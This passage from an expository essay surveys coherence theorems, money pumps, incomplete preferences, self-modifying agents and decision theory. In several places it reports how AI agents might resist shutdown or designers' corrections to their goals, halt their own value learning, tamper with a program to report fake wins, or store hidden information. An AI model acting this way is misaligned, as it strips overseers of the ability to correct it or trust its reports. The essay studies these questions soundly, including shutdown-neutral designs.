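Many writers on AI safety have claimed that "coherence theorems" establish Omohundro's fourth step. On this view, an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) examines the theorems these writers cite and finds that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which use sets of bets that guarantee a loss, restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

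One critic responded by proving that if an agent has a price for switching between any two possible worlds, and no sequence of switches can pump money out of it, then its preferences aren't circular. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that ruling out circular preferences is much weaker than requiring an agent to maximize expected utility. The theorem also assumes completeness, since the agent must have a price for every switch. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics but disagreeing over whether earlier writers had made a mistake or only left out an assumption.

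An agent can violate completeness even if preferences are patterns of choice. Thornley distinguishes two ways of lacking a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar comes with the egg. Thornley calls this second way of lacking a preference a preferential gap, and an agent that has one violates completeness.

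A gap in an agent's preferences can also lead to a loss. The agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between the album and either of them. It starts with the egg and the dollar, and a trader offers the album in exchange for both. The agent has no reason to refuse, so it may accept. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and again the agent may accept. It now has the egg without the dollar, although it could have kept both.

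Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, the agent refuses A and keeps B. It still has no preference between A and B, so refusing A doesn't go against anything it wants. It will end up with A+ or B, never A.

Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference, if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it foresees the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. With foresight, it would not have done so if Y and Z were both worse than X. Now suppose that Y is worse than X, so the policy requires the agent to take Z. This would go against a preference only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X by transitivity, and the agent would not have turned down X.

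Unlike an agent with a gap, the agent with circular preferences would have to act against one of its preferences to follow the same policy. Suppose it refuses to pay $1 for its Cardiff ticket and then turns down Bangkok. The policy forbids it to take Amsterdam, which it likes less than Bangkok, so it keeps Cardiff for free. It avoids the loss, but only by acting against its preference for Amsterdam over Cardiff.

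### Gustafsson's defence of completeness

Gustafsson grants that the simple pump only permits an agent with a gap to lose, and designs another that is meant to compel it. The agent holds the egg, and a few dollars make no difference to its gap between the egg and the album. It hears up to four offers, and again trading ends when it accepts one:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
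3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

The agent might accept or refuse the fourth offer. If it refuses the third, it therefore risks paying $1 and getting the album, which is worse than getting the album free, and it can't end up with anything it prefers to the album. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent should guard against such a risk, so it would accept the third offer. At the second offer, it would then be choosing between the album and paying $2 for the egg, and might choose either. If it refuses the first offer, it therefore risks paying $2 for the egg, and it can't end up with anything it prefers to the egg for $1. So it accepts the first offer and pays $1 for an egg it could have kept for free.

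Critics think the precaution is unnecessary because the agent can refuse the first offer and avoid making a bad choice later. Under Thornley's policy, the agent won't pay $2 after refusing to pay $1, and it won't pay $1 for the album after refusing it for free. It ends up with either the egg or the album and has lost nothing.

Gustafsson excludes this solution by assuming that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still get. That may be a fair condition on ideal rationality, since an offer that is no longer available doesn't make the album any worse. It is less convincing as an account of what an agent has reason to change, because an agent that remembers what it has turned down can avoid every loss in this example and has no obvious reason to forget.

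One might also object that completeness requires an agent to rank more pairs of things than any mind could hold. Gustafsson replies that the agent needs only a method for ranking two options when it compares them, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. This answers the objection about memory, but someone who has carefully compared the egg and the album and still can't rank them lacks such a method, and the money pump doesn't provide one.

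Some critics argue that the policy effectively completes the agent's preferences. After giving up A+ for B, the agent acts as if B were at least as good as A+ and therefore better than A. Throughout a series of trades, it may look like an agent that tossed a coin between two utility functions at the start and then maximised the one it picked. This describes its behaviour within the series fairly, but if the agent began another day with B and no history of refusals, it might swap B for A without hesitation. Bales, who is interested only in modelling behaviour, suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds for that purpose. But an agent deciding what to value can avoid these losses without settling how the egg and the album compare.

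The dispute also affects the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, though his argument against cyclic preferences does not. If the argument for completeness fails, an agent with incomplete preferences can accept that cyclic preferences would leave it open to exploitation and still reject the arguments for the other three axioms.

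### Gaps by design

Some researchers now want AI systems to have incomplete preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains Thornley's reason. Thornley proved, under six assumptions, that an agent will try to stop anyone from pressing its off switch if it prefers what it expects to get by staying on, and will try to have the switch pressed if it prefers what it expects to get by being shut down. An agent with no preference between histories of different lengths could avoid both behaviours.

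Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents of this kind in 2026. In one test, an agent collects coins on a small grid and can press a button that delays its shutdown. Training rewards it for being equally likely to choose each game length and for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time it has. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game ten. An ordinary agent always delays its shutdown and collects ten coins. One of Cullen's agents delays it half the time and averages (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 10) = 5.5. Its usefulness score, which divides the coins it collects by the most it could have collected in a game of that length, is still perfect:

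(0.5 × 1/1) + (0.5 × 10/10) = 1.

If the long game offered a thousand coins, the score would stay at 1 while the agent missed about half of them.

By its own standards, though, the agent has lost nothing, because it doesn't prefer the longer game. Only whoever wanted the coins has lost anything. A designer may therefore have a good reason to fill a gap in the agent's preferences even if the agent has no reason to fill it. A designer may also have a good reason to leave a gap open for safety. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities (2025)* also defends incompleteness, using a game in which a machine tries to satisfy the preferences that a person communicates to it. If those preferences have gaps, a machine that filled them would be acting on rankings that the person doesn't have.

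### What coherence is worth

Even circular preferences may not be worth correcting. Bales points out that an agent gains nothing by protecting itself against exploitation that will never happen. Suppose the professor has a 1% chance of meeting a dean who would take $60. The expected loss is 60 cents, which hardly justifies spending an afternoon revising preferences. Coherence is also poor protection against people who lie, make threats or know more about the stock market, so an agent worried about such people might do better to study finance.

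Company boards show that circular preferences can be survivable. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Yet many boards in competitive markets decide by majority vote. Bales infers that the losses from exploitation are small or outweighed by the benefits of voting.

Becoming coherent can also be costly by the agent's present standards. If the holiday agent reverses its preference for Amsterdam over Cardiff, it will later pay $1 to swap an Amsterdam ticket for a Cardiff one, which by its present preferences is paying to be worse off. Suppose it now values Amsterdam at $5 more than Cardiff and expects to make one such swap a year. By its present standards, the change would cost it $6 a year, twice the $3 it would lose by going round the circle once a year.

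The agent might find a cheaper repair. If it would pay only $1 to have Cardiff instead of Bangkok, it could reverse that preference and rank Bangkok first, Amsterdam second and Cardiff third. One unwanted swap a year would then cost it $2, the $1 price plus the $1 it would have paid to have Cardiff instead. That is less than the $3 it saves. The money pump gives the agent a reason to break the circle somewhere, and it can decide where by comparing the strengths of its preferences.

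Continuity has even less support. An agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a risk of 1%, 0.1% or any smaller amount. This may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so it doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss. Gustafsson and Bales agree that nobody has found a true money pump against such preferences.

Bales concludes that the risk of exploitation will push advanced AI towards expected utility, mostly in situations that it often meets or where others are likely to take advantage of it. This gives an agent choosing how to decide a reason to fix its preferences in those situations rather than everywhere. A trader who deals in the same three currencies every day should make sure that their preferences among them don't form a circle, but can leave the egg and the album unranked as long as they remember what they have turned down.

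## Would an agent that can change itself end up rational?

An agent that has repaired its most wasteful preferences might go on to repair its memory, its beliefs or its way of choosing. Each repair produces a slightly different agent, which then makes the next repair. Omohundro expected this process to lead to expected utility maximisation. Krueger (2019), in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, gives the name "convergent rationality thesis" to the general idea that AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable. Krueger uses "rational" loosely here, to describe a system that takes whatever means best serve its goal.

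A program that learns to label pictures and aims for accuracy can't get to 100% through better predictions alone if some of the pictures are ambiguous. But if it could replace the test pictures with pictures of cats, it could score perfectly by always answering "cat". In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning programs don't do this kind of thing even when they can. A strong version of the thesis predicts that they would start to, given enough capacity and training.

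Krueger suspects that this is wrong, mainly because rationality looks like a design choice. A designer can make a program that cares only about the next step, or give it a false model of its environment that it can't revise. Such limits may not fully hold, though. One reader of Krueger's post recalled a simulated robot that OpenAI had trained without any memory. OpenAI believed that the robot sometimes stored information in its arms.

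Another reader, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, expects advanced AI to pursue goals mainly because people will build it to do so. That may well be right, but the thesis is about what systems would become without designers' help.

### Rational agents as fixed points

The forum post *Why will an AGI be rational?* imagines a space of all possible agents, in which an agent moves from point to point as it modifies itself. A fixed point is an agent that would choose not to change itself. The post argues that most agents will end up at a rational fixed point, because an agent that notices its own irrationality will usually regard it as a flaw and remove it.

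Its example is hyperbolic discounting, a way of valuing future rewards that makes preferences reverse as time passes. Suppose an agent values a reward of x that is t days away at

x / (1 + t),

and can have either 10 on a certain day or 15 on the day after.

| Days until the 10 | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 15/12 = 1.25 | The 15 |
| 1 | 10/2 = 5 | 15/3 = 5 | Indifferent |
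| 0 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 | The 10 |

Ten days ahead, the agent wants the 15, but it can foresee taking the 10 when the day comes. It therefore has a reason to bind itself, perhaps by giving someone else control of the choice or by editing its own code. By its present values, binding itself gains 1.25 − 0.91 = 0.34, so it should do it if any resulting loss is smaller than that. It has to act more than a day ahead, because after that it will no longer want to.

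An agent that discounts exponentially doesn't have this problem. If it multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for each day of delay, the 15 is worth 1.35 times as much as the 10, however far away they are.

But the hyperbolic agent has no particular reason to turn itself into an exponential one. A successor that keeps counting delays from today would best serve its present values. On day 10, this successor would still value the 10 at 10/11 and the 15 at 15/12, and would take the 15. Its preferences no longer reverse, so it is coherent in this respect. It also becomes very patient. By day 1,000, it values a reward one day away at 1,001/1,002 of the same reward received immediately. If the agent had instead waited until day 10 to change itself, its successor would have counted delays from day 10 and taken the 10. Self-modification removes the inconsistency, but the agent's resulting values depend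 on when it makes the change.

Donald Hobson, commenting on Krueger's post, describes an agent that cares only about the next hour. It would build a successor that cares only about the first hour after its own creation. Aeons later, the successor might rule the universe and spend all its resources on trying to travel back to that hour, and on the possibility that its clock is wrong and the hour isn't over.

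### Flaws that survive

*Why will an AGI be rational?* accepts that some irrational agents are fixed points too. An agent might have flaws and a strong aversion to correcting any of them. If the hyperbolic agent counted any change to its way of valuing rewards as a loss of 1, it would not change to gain 0.34. If it faced several such choices, the gains might add up to more than 1, but a strong enough aversion would still outweigh them.

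The post dismisses these fixed points as somewhat artificial and much less numerous than the rational ones. Their number doesn't show how often agents would end up irrational, because a single irrational fixed point could attract agents from a large part of the space. They may also be less artificial than the post suggests, since many people have held beliefs that included a warning against doubting them, and those beliefs have lasted for centuries.

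Some flaws can disappear when an agent builds a successor, even if the agent never recognises them. A commenter on *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* imagines an agent that is perfectly rational except that its designer has made it certain that 51 (3 × 17) is prime. The agent doesn't build this certainty into its successor, because it expects any competent successor to work out that 51 is prime. The successor instead works out that 51 is not prime. But if the agent tested its successor's arithmetic before switching it on, it would presumably conclude that the successor was faulty and change it to treat 51 as prime.

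Krueger guesses that imperfect agents will sometimes try to become more rational but may be unable to pass certain limits. Krueger compares this to the transfinite numbers that Lipman used to extend his levels of options. If you start at 1 and keep adding 1, the numbers grow forever but never reach ω, the first number after all the finite ones. If you start at ω, adding 1 takes you to ω + 1. Similarly, an agent might need to start with a certain kind of rationality to go beyond it.

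For example, suppose an agent can only consider hypotheses that leave out other minds. It could keep getting faster and more accurate within those hypotheses. But it would judge any proposed successor by how well it expected the successor to do in a world without other minds, so it would see no point in one that could think about them.

This is a guess supported by an analogy, and Krueger doubts that rationality can be measured on a single scale. Krueger also points out that random changes and competition could push AI systems past limits they would never choose to cross. As with Alchian's firms, the population would then become more rational without any agent becoming so through its own reasoning.

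### The Löbian obstacle

Logic supplies a more exact example of such a limit. A cautious agent might modify itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. For example, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a self-improving program, may rewrite any part of its code, but only once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, asked whether an agent of this kind could approve a successor much like itself, which could approve another, and so on. They called such agents tiling agents, because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward design runs into a problem that they called the Löbian obstacle:

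1. The agent acts only if it can prove from its axioms, T, that the act is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms.
3. A useful successor will find acts that the agent hasn't thought of. The agent can't check these one by one in advance, so it needs a general proof that they will all be safe.
4. The obvious argument is that the successor will act only if T proves the act safe, and that whatever T proves is true.
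5. To use this argument, the agent has to prove from T that whatever T proves about safety is true.
6. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system like T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only when it can already prove S itself.

If the agent could complete the fifth step for every act, then by Löb's theorem it could prove that every act was safe, including destroying its own hardware. So the agent can't complete that step for every act if its axioms are consistent and don't already imply that every act is safe.

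The agent can approve a successor with weaker axioms. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic, let T1 add the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 add the same assumption about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T3 can approve a successor that uses T2, which can approve one that uses T1, which can approve one that uses T0, where the series ends. Starting with T1,000 would allow a thousand generations, but this would not be self-improvement, because each generation could prove less than the one before.

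Oddly, there may be nothing wrong with the stronger successor. The agent already relies on T for every decision it makes, yet it can't approve another agent that does the same. People don't seem to have this problem, because they seldom wait for a proof before trusting their own future judgement.

LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives a more everyday example of the same kind of trust. A chess player who decides to think for another minute doesn't know what those thoughts will be, but expects them to be aimed at winning. An agent is reflectively stable, or a fixed point, if it thinks the way it wants to think. The question is which agents can be reflectively stable without predicting their own thoughts in detail.

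Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, though he didn't show that such agents would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that some of them would. By its definition, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version.

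Demski and colleagues' simplest result concerns an agent that makes a single decision, choosing a plan for every possible situation. If the agent's success depends only on what it does and not on how it thinks, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could instead plan to do whatever the modified version would have done. They find this unsatisfying because the agent has no later decision to trust.

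A more interesting result covers an agent that decides case by case and doesn't know exactly what it will do later, only that it will follow the same decision procedure. The result needs two severe assumptions. Each self-modification can change only one later response, and the agent must estimate the value of its best later act as highly as if it already knew which act that was. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

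A later working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes this second assumption. Errors in the estimate add to the final result, so an agent that underestimates the value of its later choices by at most 0.1 will prefer a self-modification by at most 0.1. To become fully stable, it would have to reduce that error to zero by learning. But Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

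### When a rational agent keeps its goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that maximises expected value perfectly and doesn't need proofs. At every step, the agent can replace its utility function or its policy (its rule for choosing acts). Whether it keeps its goals depends on how it evaluates the future.

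In one example, an agent gets rewards for winning at chess and discovers a bug in the program it plays through. It can type a command that gives it a new utility function, which equals 1 whatever happens. Suppose it wins 60% of its games now, but would win only 5% after the change because it would no longer be trying.

| Agent | How it judges the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it |
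|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have at the time | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that it will go on choosing as it does now | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, predicting how its changed self would choose | 0.6 | 0.05 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the command, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal, as Omohundro expected intelligent systems in general to do. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version of it will serve the original goal as well as the first version would have in its place.

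Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only if it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop this condition, so their agent may also make changes that don't affect its performance, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

The theorem shows that a perfect maximiser of the realistic kind will stay one, but not that any other agent would become one. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened, since this would leave the utility function unchanged.

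An agent that protects its goals can also cause problems. If its designers made a mistake in its utility function, it will resist their attempts to fix it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent will prefer to stop that learning. It may also remove its habit of exploring, because trying unfamiliar acts usually lowers expected utility. This is a problem for agents that are supposed to become rational through experience, such as the inductive agents of Oesterheld and colleagues, which have to keep testing hypotheses forever.

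### How small errors can grow

Everitt and colleagues assume an agent that does not need to improve. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) applies the same model to agents that make mistakes. Such an agent receives between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each step and multiplies future utility by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a future with 1 unit at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

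They consider four kinds of imperfection and calculate how much future value the agent could lose to each in the worst case, measured from its current step.

| Imperfection | Limit on the loss | Example with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that fall short of the best by up to ε | ε/γ^(t−1) at step t, but never more than 1/(1−γ) | With ε = 0.1: 0.1 at step 1, 2.4 at step 31, and all 10 from step 45 |
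| A utility function that is wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1−γ) | With ε = 0.01: 0.2 |
| Predictions that are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | With ε = 0.01: about 1.7 |
| Too much discounting, when the correct factor is γ\* | About (2γ\*^k − 1)/(1−γ\*), where k is the number of steps after which the agent halves a reward's value | With γ\* = 0.99: about 87 out of a possible 100 |

Only the first kind of loss grows with time. The agent chooses its successors by what they are worth to it now, and it hardly cares about the distant future. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at step 1. Since the agent's choices at step 1 fall short by at most ε,

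γ^(t−1) × δ ≤ ε, and so δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1).

Tětek and colleagues give an example that comes close to this limit. An agent earns 1 for each step in which it works and 0 for each step in which it idles. Each version chooses the next, and they all work through step 44 and idle forever after that. With γ = 0.9, the discounted loss measured from step 1 is 0.9^44/(1 − 0.9) = 0.097, which is within the permitted error of 0.1. The agent therefore counts as nearly perfect at step 1, even though it earns none of the reward available from step 45 on.

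An agent that kept its original way of choosing would stay within 0.1 of the best possible result at every step, partly because the model assumes that this way of choosing is equally accurate in every situation. A real agent that never changed its way of choosing could also go wrong after 44 steps, in circumstances it had never met before. The comparison therefore shows how self-modification can destroy accuracy that would otherwise have lasted, but is less informative about agents whose accuracy would have declined anyway.

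The losses in the other three rows don't grow, because a perfect maximiser chooses successors that do well by its own slightly mistaken beliefs or goals. But it doesn't correct those mistakes. For example, the agent that uses a discount factor of 0.9 when 0.99 would be right prefers seven good steps followed by nothing to seven empty steps followed by good ones forever. By the correct factor, the first future is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2. The hyperbolic agent had a reason to change because its preferences were going to reverse, but this agent's preferences are coherent and never reverse, so it sees nothing to repair.

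These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They also assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody outside can correct it. The growing loss is harmless to anyone who cares as little about the future as the discount factor implies. It matters if the designer cares about the long run and introduced the discount factor only to make the agent's calculations manageable.

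### Can an imperfect agent carry out its own repairs?

Whether an agent can repair a fault in itself depends largely on whether the fault affects the judgement it uses to make the repair. The hyperbolic agent can deal with its impatience because it judges the choice from ten days away, when neither reward is close enough to tempt it. Someone who is bad at arithmetic can safely decide to buy a calculator. But a bad judge of character who looks for a trustworthy adviser may choose a swindler.

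The agent that makes slightly bad choices is in this second position, because it can also choose a slightly wrong successor. Knowing about its errors may not make it more careful because, as Tětek and colleagues point out, any thinking it does about them in their model is open to the same errors. They leave open whether an agent that could reason more accurately about its own limits would be more reluctant to modify itself.

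The risk grows as an agent makes more changes to itself. If each change has a 99.9% chance of being harmless, independently of the others, the chance that a thousand changes are all harmless is only about 37%. An agent can reduce the danger by keeping its old version, testing the new one and going back if something looks wrong. This works for a bug that makes the agent lose at chess, but it is much less reliable for a change in the agent's goals, because the new version may see nothing wrong with its new goals.

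Designers can avoid some of this by preventing the agent from changing its method of improvement, but this limits how far it can improve. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that the self-improving AI agents of the time relied on rigid methods, which often failed on new kinds of task and had trouble keeping up as the agents became more capable. They want agents to evaluate and adapt their own ways of learning. An agent that did this well could improve much further, but its mistakes could also damage the process that is supposed to correct them.

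Another approach is to let an unreliable agent propose changes and have something more reliable check them. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes programs that can rewrite the rules they run by. A person, a language model or a search program may suggest a new rule, but must also supply a proof that the rule meets some requirement. A small, trusted program checks the proof, so the proposer doesn't have to be reliable.

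In Amin's main example, a new rule may extend the system but must not change anything that already worked. The checker accepts a rule that treats a number at the start of an expression as an instruction to multiply, so (2 3 4) gives 24 and (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a rule that would double every numerical result.

Something has to supply both the checker and the requirement. In Amin's system, the program can change what a checker requires, but only if another checker one level up approves. The requirement in this example is also very conservative. An agent that accepted only changes that met it would never break anything that worked, but it also could not correct an old rule that had always given wrong answers.

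## Which decision theory would an agent choose for itself?

An agent that rewrites itself to maximise expected utility still has to decide how to calculate it. An option's expected utility depends on how likely each outcome is if the agent takes that option, and philosophers disagree about what "if" means here. So two agents with the same beliefs and utilities can make different choices if they follow different decision theories.

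### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take just the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already guessed your choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if they expected you to one-box.

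Your choice is strong evidence about what the predictor did. If dollars measure utility, the options are worth

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000;
- both boxes: (0.99 × 1,000) + (0.01 × 1,001,000) = 11,000.

But the predictor has left, and nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box. If p is the probability that it is full, taking only that box has an expected value of $1,000,000p, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000p + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

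Evidential decision theory uses the first calculation, with the probabilities you would have if you learned that you had taken the option. Causal decision theory uses the second, which counts only what your choice would cause. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a third theory, on which you treat your decision as the output of a procedure and ask which output would have the best results. Two working calculators will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048 because they compute the same sum, although neither affects the other. Similarly, if the predictor has an accurate model of how you decide, your choice and their prediction match because both come from the same procedure, so on this theory you should take one box.

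Functional and evidential decision theory differ when a correlation has nothing to do with how you decide. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also usually gives them lung cancer. An evidential decision theorist who enjoys smoking will still avoid it, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. (Some evidentialists have amended the theory to avoid this result.)

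| Theory | What the agent compares | Newcomb's problem | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | How good it would be to learn that it had taken each option | One box | Abstains |
| Causal | What each option would cause | Both boxes | Smokes |
| Functional | What would follow if its decision procedure gave each answer | One box | Smokes |

Functional decision theory is the least developed of the three. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defends it in a leading philosophy journal, but nobody has a general method for working out what depends on a decision procedure.

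All three theories require an agent to maximise expected utility, so an agent with coherent preferences and beliefs could follow any of them and be rational in the narrow sense. In this debate, however, philosophers usually call a choice rational if it follows the correct decision theory, whichever that is.

### Choosing before the prediction

Suppose a causal decision theorist can choose its disposition before the predictor examines it. Its disposition will then help cause the prediction. A disposition to take one box is worth $990,000 on average and a disposition to take both is worth $11,000, so the agent makes itself a one-boxer, and would pay up to $979,000 to do so. If it gets no such chance before the prediction, it takes both boxes. In both cases it does whatever has the best effects from that moment on. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same agent would pay nothing to bind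 itself to give up smoking in the lesion example, because this would not make cancer less likely.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe a causal decision theorist that is about to be copied and then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, the agent sees that if it makes itself a cooperator, its copy will be one too, and it will get 2 instead of 1. After the copying, it regards the copy's choice as independent of its own and expects to gain 1 by defecting. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

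An agent that can foresee this will want to stop its later self from choosing by causal decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein argue that it will build a successor that always does what would have seemed best at the time of the modification, judged by its effects from then on. For example, if the agent modifies itself on Tuesday and a predictor examines it on Wednesday, the modification affects the prediction, so the successor takes one box. If the predictor examined it on Monday, the modification came too late to affect the prediction, so the successor takes both boxes, even if they aren't opened for another ten years, and usually finds only $1,000.

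### Blackmail with an old copy

This weakness could be expensive. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a researcher has obtained a wealthy agent's original code and can use it to predict what the agent will do. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can modify itself to refuse.

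If the agent were the kind that takes this chance, the researcher would see that in the original code and leave the agent alone. But a causal decision theorist reasons that it can't affect what the researcher finds in the old code. If the researcher finds that the agent will pay, the virus is coming anyway and refusing would cost another $50 million. If the researcher finds that it will refuse, there will be no virus and the modification gains nothing. So the agent doesn't modify itself. If it is sure that the virus is coming, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the modification.

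An agent that followed updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, would refuse to pay. Such an agent chooses the best policy (a plan for every possible observation) without first taking into account what it has observed. It also assumes that every copy or accurate model of its decision procedure will choose as it does. A causal decision theorist can adopt a version of the policy idea, because sticking to a policy has good effects on later predictions. It has no reason to adopt the assumption about copies, since it believes its choice has no influence on a copy that already exists. This is the basis for the claim that a causal decision theorist can't turn itself into an updateless agent, since it would never see a reason to run the code even if it could write it.

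The argument assumes the agent knows it is the original. If it thought it might be the copy running on the researcher's computer, its choice could affect the researcher's decision, and even a causal decision theorist might refuse to pay.

Evidential decision theorists would also want to change. Suppose an agent believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows the truth, and can predict the agent perfectly, demands $100 million in two cases: if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. When the demand arrives, an evidential decision theorist pays, because paying would show that there is no scandal. The average losses are

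- for an agent disposed to pay: (0.996 × 100) + (0.004 × 150) = $100.2 million;
- for an agent disposed to refuse: 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million.

Before any demand arrives, then, an evidential decision theorist would bind itself to refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that an agent using functional decision theory would be reflectively stable if the problems it faces are fair. They call a problem fair if the result depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides. They have no formal definition of fairness and no proof, so this is a conjecture based on the cases they have tried.

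### Is it rational to act on a useful disposition?

Philosophers were discussing this kind of choice long before anyone proposed functional decision theory. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines that his car has broken down in the desert at night. He promises a stranger a large reward for driving him home, to be paid when they arrive. But he cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what will be worse for him. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows he won't pay. The stranger can see this and drives off.

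Parfit would have been better off with a disposition to keep such promises. He concluded that it can be rational to make yourself disposed to act irrationally, but that the acts are still irrational. David Gauthier disagreed. In 1986 he argued that if it is rational to adopt a disposition to cooperate with other cooperators, it is also rational to act on it. He later narrowed the claim, arguing that you should carry out a plan only if you will still be better off than if you had never adopted it. On this view, the hitchhiker should pay, because being home and poorer is better than being left in the desert. Someone whose threat has failed need not carry it out if doing so would leave them worse off than if they had never made it.

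Gauthier's hitchhiker must actually have adopted the plan, but Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010 that people should act as they would have bound themselves to act, even if they never had the chance to bind themselves. In *Rationality and Success* (2013), Greene defends a similar rule, that an agent should follow the plan that would have had the highest expected value at the beginning. Greene sees the hitchhiker's problem as a version of Newcomb's problem in which the second box is already open. Someone who has arrived home can see that the rescue has happened, just as someone looking into an open box can see the million.

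Greene holds that rational ways of deciding are those that reliably produce what is valuable, given the agent's beliefs. Success is therefore part of what rationality means, so a useful disposition is likely to be rational to follow. Greene also predicts that people will tend to adopt norms of this kind if they have enough time and a varied enough environment, because those who follow other norms keep suffering for it.

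A decision rule that is worth adopting isn't always rational to follow. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a predictor who rewards everyone who always chooses the option that comes first in the alphabet. Adopting that rule might well be worthwhile, but alphabetical order would still be a bad reason to choose arsenic over bread. They reply that this predictor is unfair because it rewards people for following a particular rule, while Newcomb's predictor rewards people who take one box, whatever their reason.

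This restriction makes the inference more plausible, but MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that it helps little until someone can say which problems are fair and why only those count. MacAskill also distinguishes the standard for judging an act from the procedure an agent should follow. A causal decision theorist can judge both acts and dispositions by their effects. Before the prediction is made, the best disposition to have is to take one box. Once the boxes are on the table, the best act is to take both, and someone who takes one acts irrationally from a disposition it was rational to acquire.

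### Bombs and blackmailers

MacAskill's main counterexample is a case where, under functional decision theory, you should take a box that you know contains a bomb. You choose between two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains the bomb, which will burn you to death if you take that box. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because they expected you to take the right-hand box, and they left a note telling you so. You are the last person alive and will never meet another predictor.

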